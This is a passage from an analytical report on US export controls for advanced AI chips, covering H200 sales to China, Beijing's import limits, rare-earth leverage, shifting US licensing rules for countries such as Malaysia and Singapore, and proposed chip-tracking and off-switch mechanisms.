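Beijing began to relax its restrictions in July. Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) reported that the government planned to let selected companies buy limited numbers if they could explain why Chinese chips would not meet their needs. In August, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. Regulators wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland. They could send chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs system, but Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* noted that Hong Kong does not have the electricity to run them. At 700 watts each, 600,000 H200s would draw 420 megawatts, not counting cooling.

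### How many H200s did China get?

The published figures conflict partly because they count different things: American permissions, Chinese permissions, chips in storage and completed sales.

| Date (2026) | Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Up to 75,000 each for about ten firms, none delivered | American licences | Reuters |
| 8 July | Possibly fewer than 200,000 in total | Expected Chinese import approvals | The Information |
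| 14 July | "Very few" | Chips shipped | Kessler's testimony |
| August | Up to 100,000 each, with 10,000 each delivered to two firms | American licences and deliveries | *Financial Times* |
| 6 November | About 10,000 each for several firms | Chips that companies obtained | One person, to Reuters |
| 6 November | About 600,000 | Chips held in Hong Kong | Two people, to Reuters |
| 17 November | $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, with no further shipments | Sales of all licensed Hopper chips to China | Nvidia's earnings call |

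The last figure is the most reliable because Nvidia gave it to its investors, but it is hard to reconcile with the Hong Kong stockpile. Dividing $2.4 billion by 600,000 gives $4,000 a chip, a small fraction of the price of an H200. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 to 96,000 chips.

An older stockpile cannot easily explain the difference. Kessler testified in mid-July that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Some chips may have arrived after 25 October, and some may belong to server makers whose purchases Nvidia does not count as sales to China. If neither explains the gap, the estimate of 600,000 is probably too high. Either way, Nvidia probably sold fewer than 100,000 H200s to Chinese buyers through licensed sales that quarter, although the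 United States had permitted at least 750,000.

H200 sales to China made up only about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the same quarter.

AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. The halt came a day after new American export rules and a week after Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, resigned. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Harvey Jones, the new chair of the board, as saying that "national security dynamics" were changing Nvidia's market. Beijing's import limits gave the company a commercial reason to stop and pressure in Washington gave it a political one, but public information does not show how much each contributed.

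### Four explanations for Beijing's restraint

**Protecting Chinese chipmakers.** The licensed imports could have overwhelmed the domestic industry. If ten companies had each bought 75,000 H200s, the chips would have had a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 11.9 billion. Huawei's maximum output for 2025 would be about 2.4 billion, a fifth of that, if all 200,000 chips were 910Cs. The 600,000 chips that Huawei reportedly planned for 2026 would still total only 7.2 billion.

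Beijing's rules also closely follow the strengths and weaknesses of Chinese chips. According to AsiaOne, officials were willing to approve H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, but wanted companies to prefer Chinese processors for inference. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government was requiring new state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. The analysts Feng quotes describe the July easing as a temporary measure that gives domestic chipmakers more time.

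One reason was fear of dependence on American chips. Washington had banned the H20 and allowed it again within about three months, and a cabinet member had said on television that the aim of selling it was to get buyers addicted. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the supply might stop. In the earlier model, a recipient should refuse when its trust in the promise is low and its outside option is improving, and both were true of China.

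Fear of dependence on foreign chips overlaps with the wish to protect domestic chipmakers, since China would escape dependence by building its own industry. But the two motives would lead to different policies on training chips. Protecting Huawei would not require limiting imports where Huawei had nothing comparable to sell, whereas a government afraid of dependence would be most careful there, because a cut-off would do the most damage. Beijing allowed H200s for training but seems to have capped them at a fraction of what companies wanted. Protection explains which uses it approved, and fear of dependence helps to explain the cap.

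Neither explanation fits well with Chinese companies' orders for a weaker Nvidia product that complies with American rules. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of these graphics cards, the RTX Pro 5500, at a combined list price of more than $35 billion. If Beijing lets the cards in, Chinese companies will still depend heavily on Nvidia and Huawei will lose a lot of inference business. But orders do not always lead to deliveries, as the H20 showed.

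One reason was security. In July 2025 a Chinese regulator said the H20 might contain means of tracking it or shutting it down remotely, citing American proposals to require location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such back door, and China published no evidence of one. Routing H200s through the United States on their way to China probably added to the suspicion.

Security concerns probably explain why officials were strictest about government work, but not the policy as a whole. If the government had seriously believed Nvidia chips could spy on their owners, it would hardly have let ByteDance and Tencent install 10,000 each in the mainland and encouraged them to run others abroad.

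China may have held back to bargain for better chips. Beijing turned down the H20 in the summer of 2025, and by December Washington was offering the H200, which would encourage any negotiator. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials wanted the United States to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal. Such memory would help China finish its own chips, so the request is consistent with Beijing wanting inputs for its own industry more than another Nvidia product.

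If Beijing was holding out for Blackwell, it had not succeeded by December 2026. It refused the H200 for about six months and then accepted small numbers, which looks more like rationing than bargaining. The better offer may have been a benefit of refusing the H20 but not the reason for it.

Chinese companies wanted the chips badly enough to pay triple the price on the unofficial market. But Washington was offering a benefit to firms, while any political concession would have had to come from the Chinese government, which saw the firms' access to the chips as a threat to its industrial policy and could stop them at the border. The interests of buyer and state were closer in the Gulf, where the buyer's chairman was the ruler's brother.

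### Was the H20 payment for rare earths?

Rare earths are metals used in the strong magnets in car motors, wind turbines, missiles and chipmaking equipment. China refines about 90% of the world's supply and makes a similar share of the magnets. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. Shortages followed within weeks. In May, Ford halted production at its Chicago plant for a week because it could not get enough magnets.

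American officials have given inconsistent accounts of whether the H20 was part of the settlement. In June 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that there was no exchange of chips for rare earths. In July Lutnick told Reuters that "we put that in the trade deal with the magnets", and Bessent said the administration had used the H20 as a negotiating chip in its talks with China.

The United States and China judged the licence from different baselines. China's commerce ministry said that the United States had approved H20 sales on its own initiative, and called on Washington to remove other restrictions.

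Beijing's actions afterwards are better evidence of what it wanted than either side's statements. If it had traded magnets for H20s, it would presumably have let its companies buy them, but within weeks it was telling them not to. Either Beijing never wanted the chip, or the chip was a minor part of a package that consisted mainly of lower tariffs and renewed access to chip-design software.

The H200 decision shows even less sign of an exchange. Trump's announcement set a price of 25% of the proceeds, which falls on Nvidia and its customers, and mentioned no commitment by the Chinese government. By Drezner's definition, the decision was not an inducement. Its defenders had other reasons for it, such as Huang's argument that American companies should not surrender the Chinese market to competitors.

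### What China got for its rare earths

China used rare earths as leverage again in the autumn, and the exchange was much more explicit. On 29 September 2025 BIS announced that companies at least half owned by firms on the Entity List would face the same restrictions as their owners, which brought thousands of Chinese subsidiaries under the controls. On 9 October China announced licensing requirements for five more rare earths. It also claimed authority over foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value, copying the logic of the American foreign direct product rule. China also said it would review applications case by case where the metals were for making advanced chips.

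Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. Then he and Xi met on 30 October, and their governments agreed to suspend both sets of measures for a year.

That counts as a success for China on most of the report's tests. The United States shelved a specific rule that it had just issued, and it had no obvious reason to do so without the pressure. China gave up only its own countermeasure, and only for a year. The result is weakest on duration, because each side could bring its measure back.

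The effect seems to have spread beyond that one rule. According to AsiaOne, by July 2026 the Commerce Department had not added a Chinese company to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. It had held off on listing DeepSeek, the memory maker ChangXin and more than 100 others that officials had flagged as security risks, because the administration wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip". Kessler defended the department, saying that enforcing the existing list was important.

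Carmakers and weapons manufacturers could not replace Chinese magnets within months, and the American government had no reason to want them to go without. Chinese companies could not fully replace Nvidia's chips either, but their government was willing to let them go short while its own industry caught up. Leverage over a country depends on how much shortage its government will accept, as well as on who controls the supply. Washington has begun helping its own industry catch up too. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, the main American rare earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price.

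### China's draft controls on AI exports

In October 2026 China moved to gain similar leverage over AI. Its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026). A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on servers abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk newsletter, 2026) adds that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

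The draft would give China much less leverage over other countries than the rare earth controls do. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. These provisions cover much of what foreigners use from China's AI industry. The United States also has stronger models of its own.

The draft would matter more to a government that wanted a Chinese company to install a closed model, or a whole computing cluster, in the government's own data centres. It would negotiate with Beijing for a licence, much as Abu Dhabi has negotiated with Washington.

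## Can a recipient trust a promise of access?

Friendly governments have a different problem from China's. Most want American chips, and most American officials want to sell to them, but Washington has changed the terms so often that buyers can hardly plan around them. The record since January 2025 is the best evidence of how far a recipient can rely on the supplier's promises.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

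The Biden administration tried to replace one-off bargaining with published terms. In the administration's last week, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule extended chip licensing worldwide and gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of its requirements.

The top tier contained the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, whose companies could buy chips fairly freely. The bottom tier contained Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, which could expect refusal. The middle tier contained well over 100 countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland, Singapore, Malaysia, Brazil and the Gulf states.

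Each middle-tier country could import chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100s. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year did not count towards this cap. A government could double its country's cap by signing an arrangement that aligned its export controls and technology security with American ones.

A company could avoid the national cap by qualifying as a validated end user, which would let it buy up to about 320,000 H100s over two years. Its data centres first had to meet strict cyber and physical security standards, including the US government's baseline for its own most sensitive unclassified cloud systems. American cloud companies could also qualify, but none could put more than 7% of its computing power in a single middle-tier country.

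This inducement was unusually clear. A recipient knew how many chips it could get, what it had to do to get more, and that its neighbours faced the same terms, but it could not know whether the next president would honour those terms.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce it. BIS argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Morrison Foerster describes protests from industry, partners and allies in the months before the announcement.

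Middle-tier governments had mostly lobbied instead of complying. The European Commission objected as soon as the rule came out, because it put ten EU members in the top tier and 17 in the middle one. Switzerland and Poland, a NATO ally, complained about being placed in the middle tier. The Gulf states took their case directly to the new administration. There is no public record of a government signing the arrangement that would have doubled its cap.

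Countries that had waited or complained saw their caps disappear, while a company that had spent those four months upgrading its security got nothing extra for it. Recipients therefore have good reason to delay complying the next time Washington publishes conditions, especially near an election.

### Offers without quantities

The Trump administration promised a replacement for the Diffusion Rule. For 18 months it made offers that were friendlier in tone but much vaguer about chips.

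The American AI Exports programme, created by executive order in July 2025, invites groups of American companies to propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications for foreign buyers. The Commerce Department selects packages, which the government can support with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. But the order requires every package to comply with export controls, so a foreign government may get help paying for a data centre without any assurance that the US will license the chips.

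Pax Silica began as a declaration that the United States and a small group of partners, including Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Israel and Britain, signed in December 2025. It covers supply chains from critical minerals to data centres. The declaration is a statement of political intent and does not set a quantity of chips or a licensing standard for signatories. In the earlier model's terms, a signatory got an unspecified V with an unknown p.

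In March 2026 Reuters reported on a third, more definite proposal, a draft rule for purchases of 200,000 chips or more. The buyer's government would have had to negotiate with Washington and offer security guarantees or investment in American AI data centres. This would have turned the UAE's bargain into a general policy. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft later that month, and Morrison Foerster's account of the rule issued in November lists no investment requirement.

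The withdrawal of the draft left recipients without published terms for access. A government that had read about the draft might have started planning investments in the United States, but it could not have known whether they would still count toward access.

### The rule of November 2026

The rule that replaced these drafts followed a scandal. Jensen Huang had left Nvidia after reports of his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. American officials suspect the former executive of spying for China. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through its regional subsidiaries, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal,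 although American officials had worried about rented chips for years.

One part of the rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. According to Morrison Foerster, compute is significant above a combined TPP of 12 million.

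The threshold is low for a large data centre. About 760 H200s would reach it, and so would 200 Blackwell Ultras, which fill 25 ordinary servers. If a 100-megawatt site holds 35,000 Blackwell Ultras, its owner could rent less than 0.6% of them to Chinese companies before the rule applied. But the threshold is reasonable as a limit on training. The 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model had a combined TPP of about 32 million, nearly three times the threshold.

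Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer over several sites, because the rule adds up data centres that share work over a network. It also covers a data centre that takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Operators that already serve such customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Officials will review applications case by case. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

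The rule also covers whole countries. Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need licences for advanced chips because, the Bureau of Industry and Security says, they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser. The Bureau warns that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under American export controls.

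Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent do not need the country licence, as long as a party to the sale files monthly reports. Microsoft can keep expanding in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor waits for permission. The exemption makes sense if the concern is who controls the chips. But it gives the recipient state a weaker promise than it may have wanted, because the state can rely on hosting data centres but not on its own companies owning one.

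### What was Pax Silica worth to Singapore?

Singapore was among the first to sign the Pax Silica declaration, but 11 months later it was on a list of diversion risks with four countries that were not among the first signatories. Membership did not protect it from a new licence requirement.

Besides signing, Singapore had helped with enforcement. Its police and customs began investigating several companies in February 2025, and in June that year it helped American officials inspect Megaspeed's goods, documents and compliance (Tham 2026, *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). Singaporean authorities say they "received limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts in the 2025 investigation (Teoh 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*).

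The American argument for tighter rules is that signed commitments and inspections did not stop chips from being diverted. If the allegations about Megaspeed are true, billions of dollars' worth passed through a company based in Singapore while Singapore's government was cooperating. A supplier can reasonably tighten its rules when a recipient's controls fail, even if the recipient acted in good faith. But this makes it harder for the recipient to plan, since it will bear the consequences of failures it could not prevent.

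Members may still benefit from how officials apply the rule. The day after Washington announced it, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Kessler of BIS, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements for trusted access. Two weeks later Helberg, the State Department's under secretary, said that Washington wanted Singapore to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres", according to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026). He added that trustworthy entities would keep their access, but did not say how a company proves it is trustworthy.

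Singapore might have got those meetings anyway, as a close security partner with a long record of cooperation. A better test will be whether its companies get licences faster, or an exemption sooner, than companies in the other four countries. Singapore's material loss is also smaller than the headlines implied. Tham notes that Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue but only 1% of the chips were in use there, because most chips recorded as sold in Singapore go straight to other countries.

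### How the five governments responded

Malaysia has the most at stake. Teoh reports industry estimates that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Serving that market was mostly legal before November, and Malaysian rules did not require data centres to disclose their end users.

Malaysia made its first concession in July 2025, when it began requiring permits for American AI chips to leave the country. Days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that Washington was drafting chip restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand, and AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) attributes the permits to American pressure. The permits were a small concession, since they target smuggling and don't restrict the rental business.

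Malaysia's response in November 2026 was much faster. On 12 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that by 18 November Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix and Johari was telling operators to follow the American rules. On 24 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related entities on the Entity List. Malaysia responded by telling data centres not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven, according to Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026).

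Johari has also proposed a law to monitor data centres. Applicants would have to disclose who operates a facility, where it is and how many graphics processors they are bringing in. That would help investigators find missing chips, but it would do less about remote access unless the final law also requires operators to identify their customers.

Much of the pressure on Malaysia came from banks. Teoh reports that lenders had stopped about half of the financing deals for new data centres by 13 November, three days before Washington announced the rule. One banker said that no lender will lend to a company once the United States starts investigating it. The market may already have been slowing, since Malaysia approved RM95.8 billion of data-centre investment in the first half of 2026 but only about RM28 billion in the third quarter. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up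 to half of the region's signed future capacity might never be built.

Singapore offered to help with American checks on companies using the chips, but Prime Minister Lawrence Wong insisted that it does not enforce other countries' export controls. Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the government was prepared for the rule and would look more closely at data centres because it did not want to become a hub for sending chips to China. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry about the effects. Earlier in the year, it had raided the office of Megaspeed's Indonesian unit in an inquiry the FBI had requested, and found server racks missing their processors.

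Brazil seems to have been the most surprised. Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026) reports that President Lula's government was assessing the rule's impact. Queiroz's *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* (2026) suggests that the rule could affect the federal government's purchase of a supercomputer, as well as private data centres that benefit from a Brazilian incentive scheme. According to The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026), Washington never explained why it included Brazil, and the most likely reason is TikTok's planned data centre at the port of Pecém. If so, Brazil is on the list partly because of TikTok, even though the other half of the rule exempts video recommendation, the company's best-known product.

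The threat almost certainly moved Malaysia more than earlier offers had. The Diffusion Rule's offer of a doubled cap produced no known agreement, whereas two episodes of pressure produced export permits, an investigation, a ban on serving seven entities and a draft law. But the comparison is unfair, because the threat was specific and immediate, while the offers were either about to lapse or specified no quantity. Malaysia also gave up little, apart from whatever Chinese business it loses, and could easily reverse its concessions.

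The Bureau's summary of the rule lists penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, but gives no steps for getting off the list. A listed country therefore has reason to do enough to avoid worse treatment, but little reason to do much more.

### Why the promises are weak

A Malaysian company with no Chinese owners has faced these terms for buying advanced chips:

| Date | Terms |
|---|---|
| Before January 2025 | No licence |
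| 13 January 2025 | A licence for all but small orders, within a national cap, to begin on 15 May |
| 13 May 2025 | No enforcement of that rule, and a promise to replace it |
| July 2025 | Press reports of a draft restricting Malaysia and Thailand |
| March 2026 | Press reports of a draft attaching conditions to the largest purchases, which Washington then withdrew |
| 19 November 2026 | A licence for any advanced chip, unless the ultimate parent is American |

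The new licence requirement took effect 22 months after the Diffusion Rule appeared, about as long as it takes to connect a large data centre. A company that chose a site when the rule appeared would have been ready for its chips roughly when the requirement took effect.

The main reason for this instability is that the executive can change export rules almost at will. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these rules from the usual duty to consult the public before they take effect, and from most court review. The November rule took effect three days after Washington announced it, and the public has until 19 January 2027 to comment on it. BIS can also suspend or revoke a licence without notice. A foreign company that has spent a billion dollars relying on the old rules has very little legal recourse.

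Changes of administration matter, but people may exaggerate their importance. Although a new president ended the Diffusion Rule, the later changes all happened under one president. Different parts of that administration were making different promises. The State Department ran Pax Silica and the Commerce Department issued licences, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. A minister who has won over Helberg or Kessler may find that other officials are making the decision.

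Congress also gives recipients reason to doubt a promise of access, mostly because it may tighten controls. In 2025 the Senate voted for a provision that would have made chipmakers offer scarce chips to American buyers before selling them to arms-embargoed countries. The final law left it out, but a later Congress could pass something similar and apply it to more countries. In describing the background to the November rule, Morrison Foerster notes predictions of intense congressional oversight.

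New demands made after a recipient has complied may do the most lasting damage to trust. BIS now makes what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of data centres that served Chinese companies before the rule. If those assertions hold, an operator that thought it was acting lawfully could face enforcement for business it did before the threshold was published. Morrison Foerster also describes a long period in which companies could not tell which parts of the Diffusion Rule still applied. BIS did not issue its guidance on Chinese-owned firms abroad until May 2026, a year after announcing it would not enforce the rule.

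Flexibility is valuable to the supplier because smugglers adapt and chips improve every year. If Washington had promised Malaysia stable terms in early 2025, it would have found it harder to act on Megaspeed. But a supplier that keeps so much freedom to change its terms should expect recipients to give its offers less weight.

### What would make them stronger?

Multi-year licences are probably the easiest improvement. Suppose a buyer needs five years of access and sees a 20% chance each year, after the first, that a rule change will end it. The buyer can expect 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41 = 3.36 years, about 67% of what it needs. If a four-year licence cut the risk to 5% a year while it lasted, the buyer could expect 4.4 years, or 88%. In the earlier model, a recipient with a good outside option needed p above 0.8 to accept. By raising p from 0.67 to 0.88, the licence would lead that recipient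 to accept an offer it would otherwise refuse.

The supplier can cancel even long-term permission, as BIS did when it withdrew validated end-user status from Samsung and SK Hynix. A multi-year licence would be worth more if BIS limited the grounds for revoking it, for example to proven diversion, and agreed to exempt orders that buyers had already paid for or to compensate those buyers.

Legislation would bind the executive more firmly. The best precedent is AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States. In December 2023 Congress passed a law that allowed the two allies to be exempted from most American defence trade licences if their own export controls were comparable. Australia rewrote its law to qualify, and the exemption began in September 2024. A similar law for chips would reward a state like Singapore for adopting its own controls, and one department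 could not withdraw that reward in a week. But AUKUS covers two of America's closest allies, and I doubt that the current Congress, which mostly wants tighter chip controls, would vote for the same treatment of Malaysia.

A treaty would be a stronger commitment on paper, but it needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties before. An agreement modeled on the US civil nuclear agreements is more realistic, since Congress reviews those without having to ratify them, and the one with the UAE has lasted since 2009. However, those agreements took years to negotiate, and reactors change much more slowly than chips. A chip agreement would have to guarantee a level of access relative to the best chips on sale, because a promise of H200s would be worth little by the end of the decade.

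American investment in the recipient should also help, since the investors will lobby against a cut-off, but in Malaysia it protected the investors' access much better than the host's. American companies were the country's largest foreign investors in the first nine months of 2026, at about RM60 billion, and Washington listed Malaysia anyway while exempting American owners.

Joint ownership works only if the Americans have control. The November rule applies according to where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters, so selling a minority stake to Americans wouldn't help a Malaysian company, but selling a majority would probably exempt it from the country licence requirement. G42 faces a similar choice before its access expires. Giving up control may be a good deal for a firm that mainly wants compute, but a government that wanted a national AI industry would lose much of what the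 chips were for.

Recipients can also protect themselves by keeping an alternative supplier. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips. The week before, BIS had warned companies that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American rules. Malaysia's government disowned the announcement within days.

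## Can access be taken back, and how long does the leverage last?

A new licence rule stops the next shipment. The supplier's power over access it has already granted depends on the form that access took.

| Form of access | What the supplier can cut off | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Chips the recipient owns | Replacements, spare parts and software support | The chips, until they fail or are not worth running |
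| Chips an American company owns in the recipient's country | The company's service | The building and its power supply, and the chips if the government seizes them |
| Rented chips abroad | All computing, at once | Any models and data it has already copied out |
| A model it queries over the internet | All use, at once | Past answers |
| A model it has downloaded | Later versions | The model |

A cloud provider can close an account in minutes, which stops any training run in progress. But the customer keeps the models it has finished and downloaded, so a cut-off hurts most if the customer runs daily services on the provider's machines.

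A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, thinks no single country is likely to contain them because people can copy them across borders so easily.

Chips that the recipient owns fall between these extremes. They keep working after a cut-off, but the owner needs parts for those that fail, software updates to run newer models efficiently, and eventually better chips.

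### How quickly does a cut-off hurt?

Suppose a state buys N chips a year for three years, each chip works for four years, and the supplier then refuses to sell more. The state still has all 3N chips in year four, 2N in year five, N in year six and none in year seven.

The state's share of the world's compute falls much sooner. If the world total doubles every year, the share halves in year four, before any chips have retired. By year five the state has two thirds of its chips and the world has four times the compute, so the state's share is a sixth of what it was.

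| Year | Chips left (four-year life) | Share of world compute, if the total doubles yearly | Share, if the total grows 2.5 times yearly | Same growth, but chips last six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3N | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 3N | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 2N | 17% | 11% | 16% |
| 6 | N | 4% | 2% | 6% |
| 7 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 2% |

(The shares are percentages of the state's share in year three.)

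The faster growth rate is closer to current estimates. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, total installed capacity will soon grow about as fast. But growth in additions has slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 and may slow further. If installed capacity grew 1.5-fold a year, the state would still have 30% of its original share in year five.

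Estimates of how long chips last vary widely. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* cites an unnamed Google architect who said heavily used chips last one to two years, or three at most. According to Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem*, Nvidia defends an estimate of four to six years, and Meta found an annual failure rate of 9%. At that rate, about 69% of chips would still work after four years if none were repaired. According to the blogger Goedecke, the head of Amazon's cloud business claimed in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100, which went on sale in 2020.

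This disagreement has only a small effect in the table, where two extra years of life raise the state's share in year five from 11% to 16%.

Chips also stop being useful for the most demanding work before they fail. Epoch AI measured how long developers kept using each chip design to train models that were among the ten largest when published. For the five modern designs it studied, the median was 3.9 years from the chip's release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. The H200 reached the market in 2024, so by this measure one that arrived in China in 2026 had about two years left for training the largest models.

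A falling share hurts most when a state wants to compete with the best models. A ministry that runs a translation service needs a roughly fixed amount of work from its chips, and that work gets cheaper each year. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Hardware costs fell only about 30% a year, so most of the saving probably came from better models and software, which help older chips too. A cut-off is therefore a much weaker threat to a state that only wants to use AI.

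### Checking where a chip is

A supplier has to detect diversion before it can punish it. In the strictest form of location verification, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. Such a reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur would rule out mainland China. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, so the chip cannot seem closer than it is unless someone extracts the key.

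Pinging chips to check their location can reveal smuggling but not remote access, because a data centre in Malaysia can rent its chips to a Chinese company without moving them.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026 that would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The department could choose pings or settle for periodic inspections. Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence.

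The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and has not confirmed his account. Its commercial interest would explain both positions, since a feature it can build may still put off customers.

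Congress may soon settle the matter. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, and that no other lawmaker still had to approve the move. The Chip Security Act is probably one of the three, since it was among the bills under consideration in November. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) says this was the first time Scott had signalled support for the three bills. As of 5 December, Congress had not passed the defence bill or published its final text.

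Another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. That would make the American refusal more credible, but it would also stop the president from offering the chips to Beijing in a trade deal.

### Limiting what a chip can do

Other mechanisms would work inside the chip. With attestation, a chip produces a signed report of the software it is running, which an inspector can check remotely. Gomes describes proposals to combine this with caps on computing power, so that a chip could run large jobs only with proof of what they were. Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside approved locations.

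Researchers have also proposed offline licensing, in which a chip needs a new digital permit after a set period or amount of use. Expiring permits would give chip suppliers leverage similar to what reactor suppliers have through fuel, and would make a sale much like a lease. The Chip Security Act requires a mechanism that reveals diversion, but does not require one that can switch off the chip.

New rules would also not cover chips already in use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. But if the world's total AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year, chips sold before a rule took effect would make up at most 16% of it two years later.

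### The cost of an off switch

An off switch protects the supplier but makes the chips worth less to the buyer. Suppose that in the earlier example, where an offer worth 10 costs 4 to accept, the chips arrive all at once and deliver their value evenly over four years. Suppose also that the buyer sees a 50% chance that the supplier will turn against it after the first year.

If the supplier cannot switch the chips off, the recipient gets the full 10 and gains 6 after costs of 4. If the supplier can switch them off, the recipient expects 2.5 from the first year and half of the remaining 7.5, or 6.25 in total, and gains only 2.25. A recipient with an outside option worth 1 would accept either offer, but one with an outside option worth 4 would accept only chips the supplier cannot switch off.

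The supplier could make up the difference by selling more. Twice as many chips with a switch would have an expected value of 12.5, and the recipient would gain 8.5. An off switch can help both sides, but only if the extra security leads the supplier to sell chips it would otherwise have refused to sell. If the supplier adds the switch to chips it would have sold anyway, the recipient gets a worse offer.

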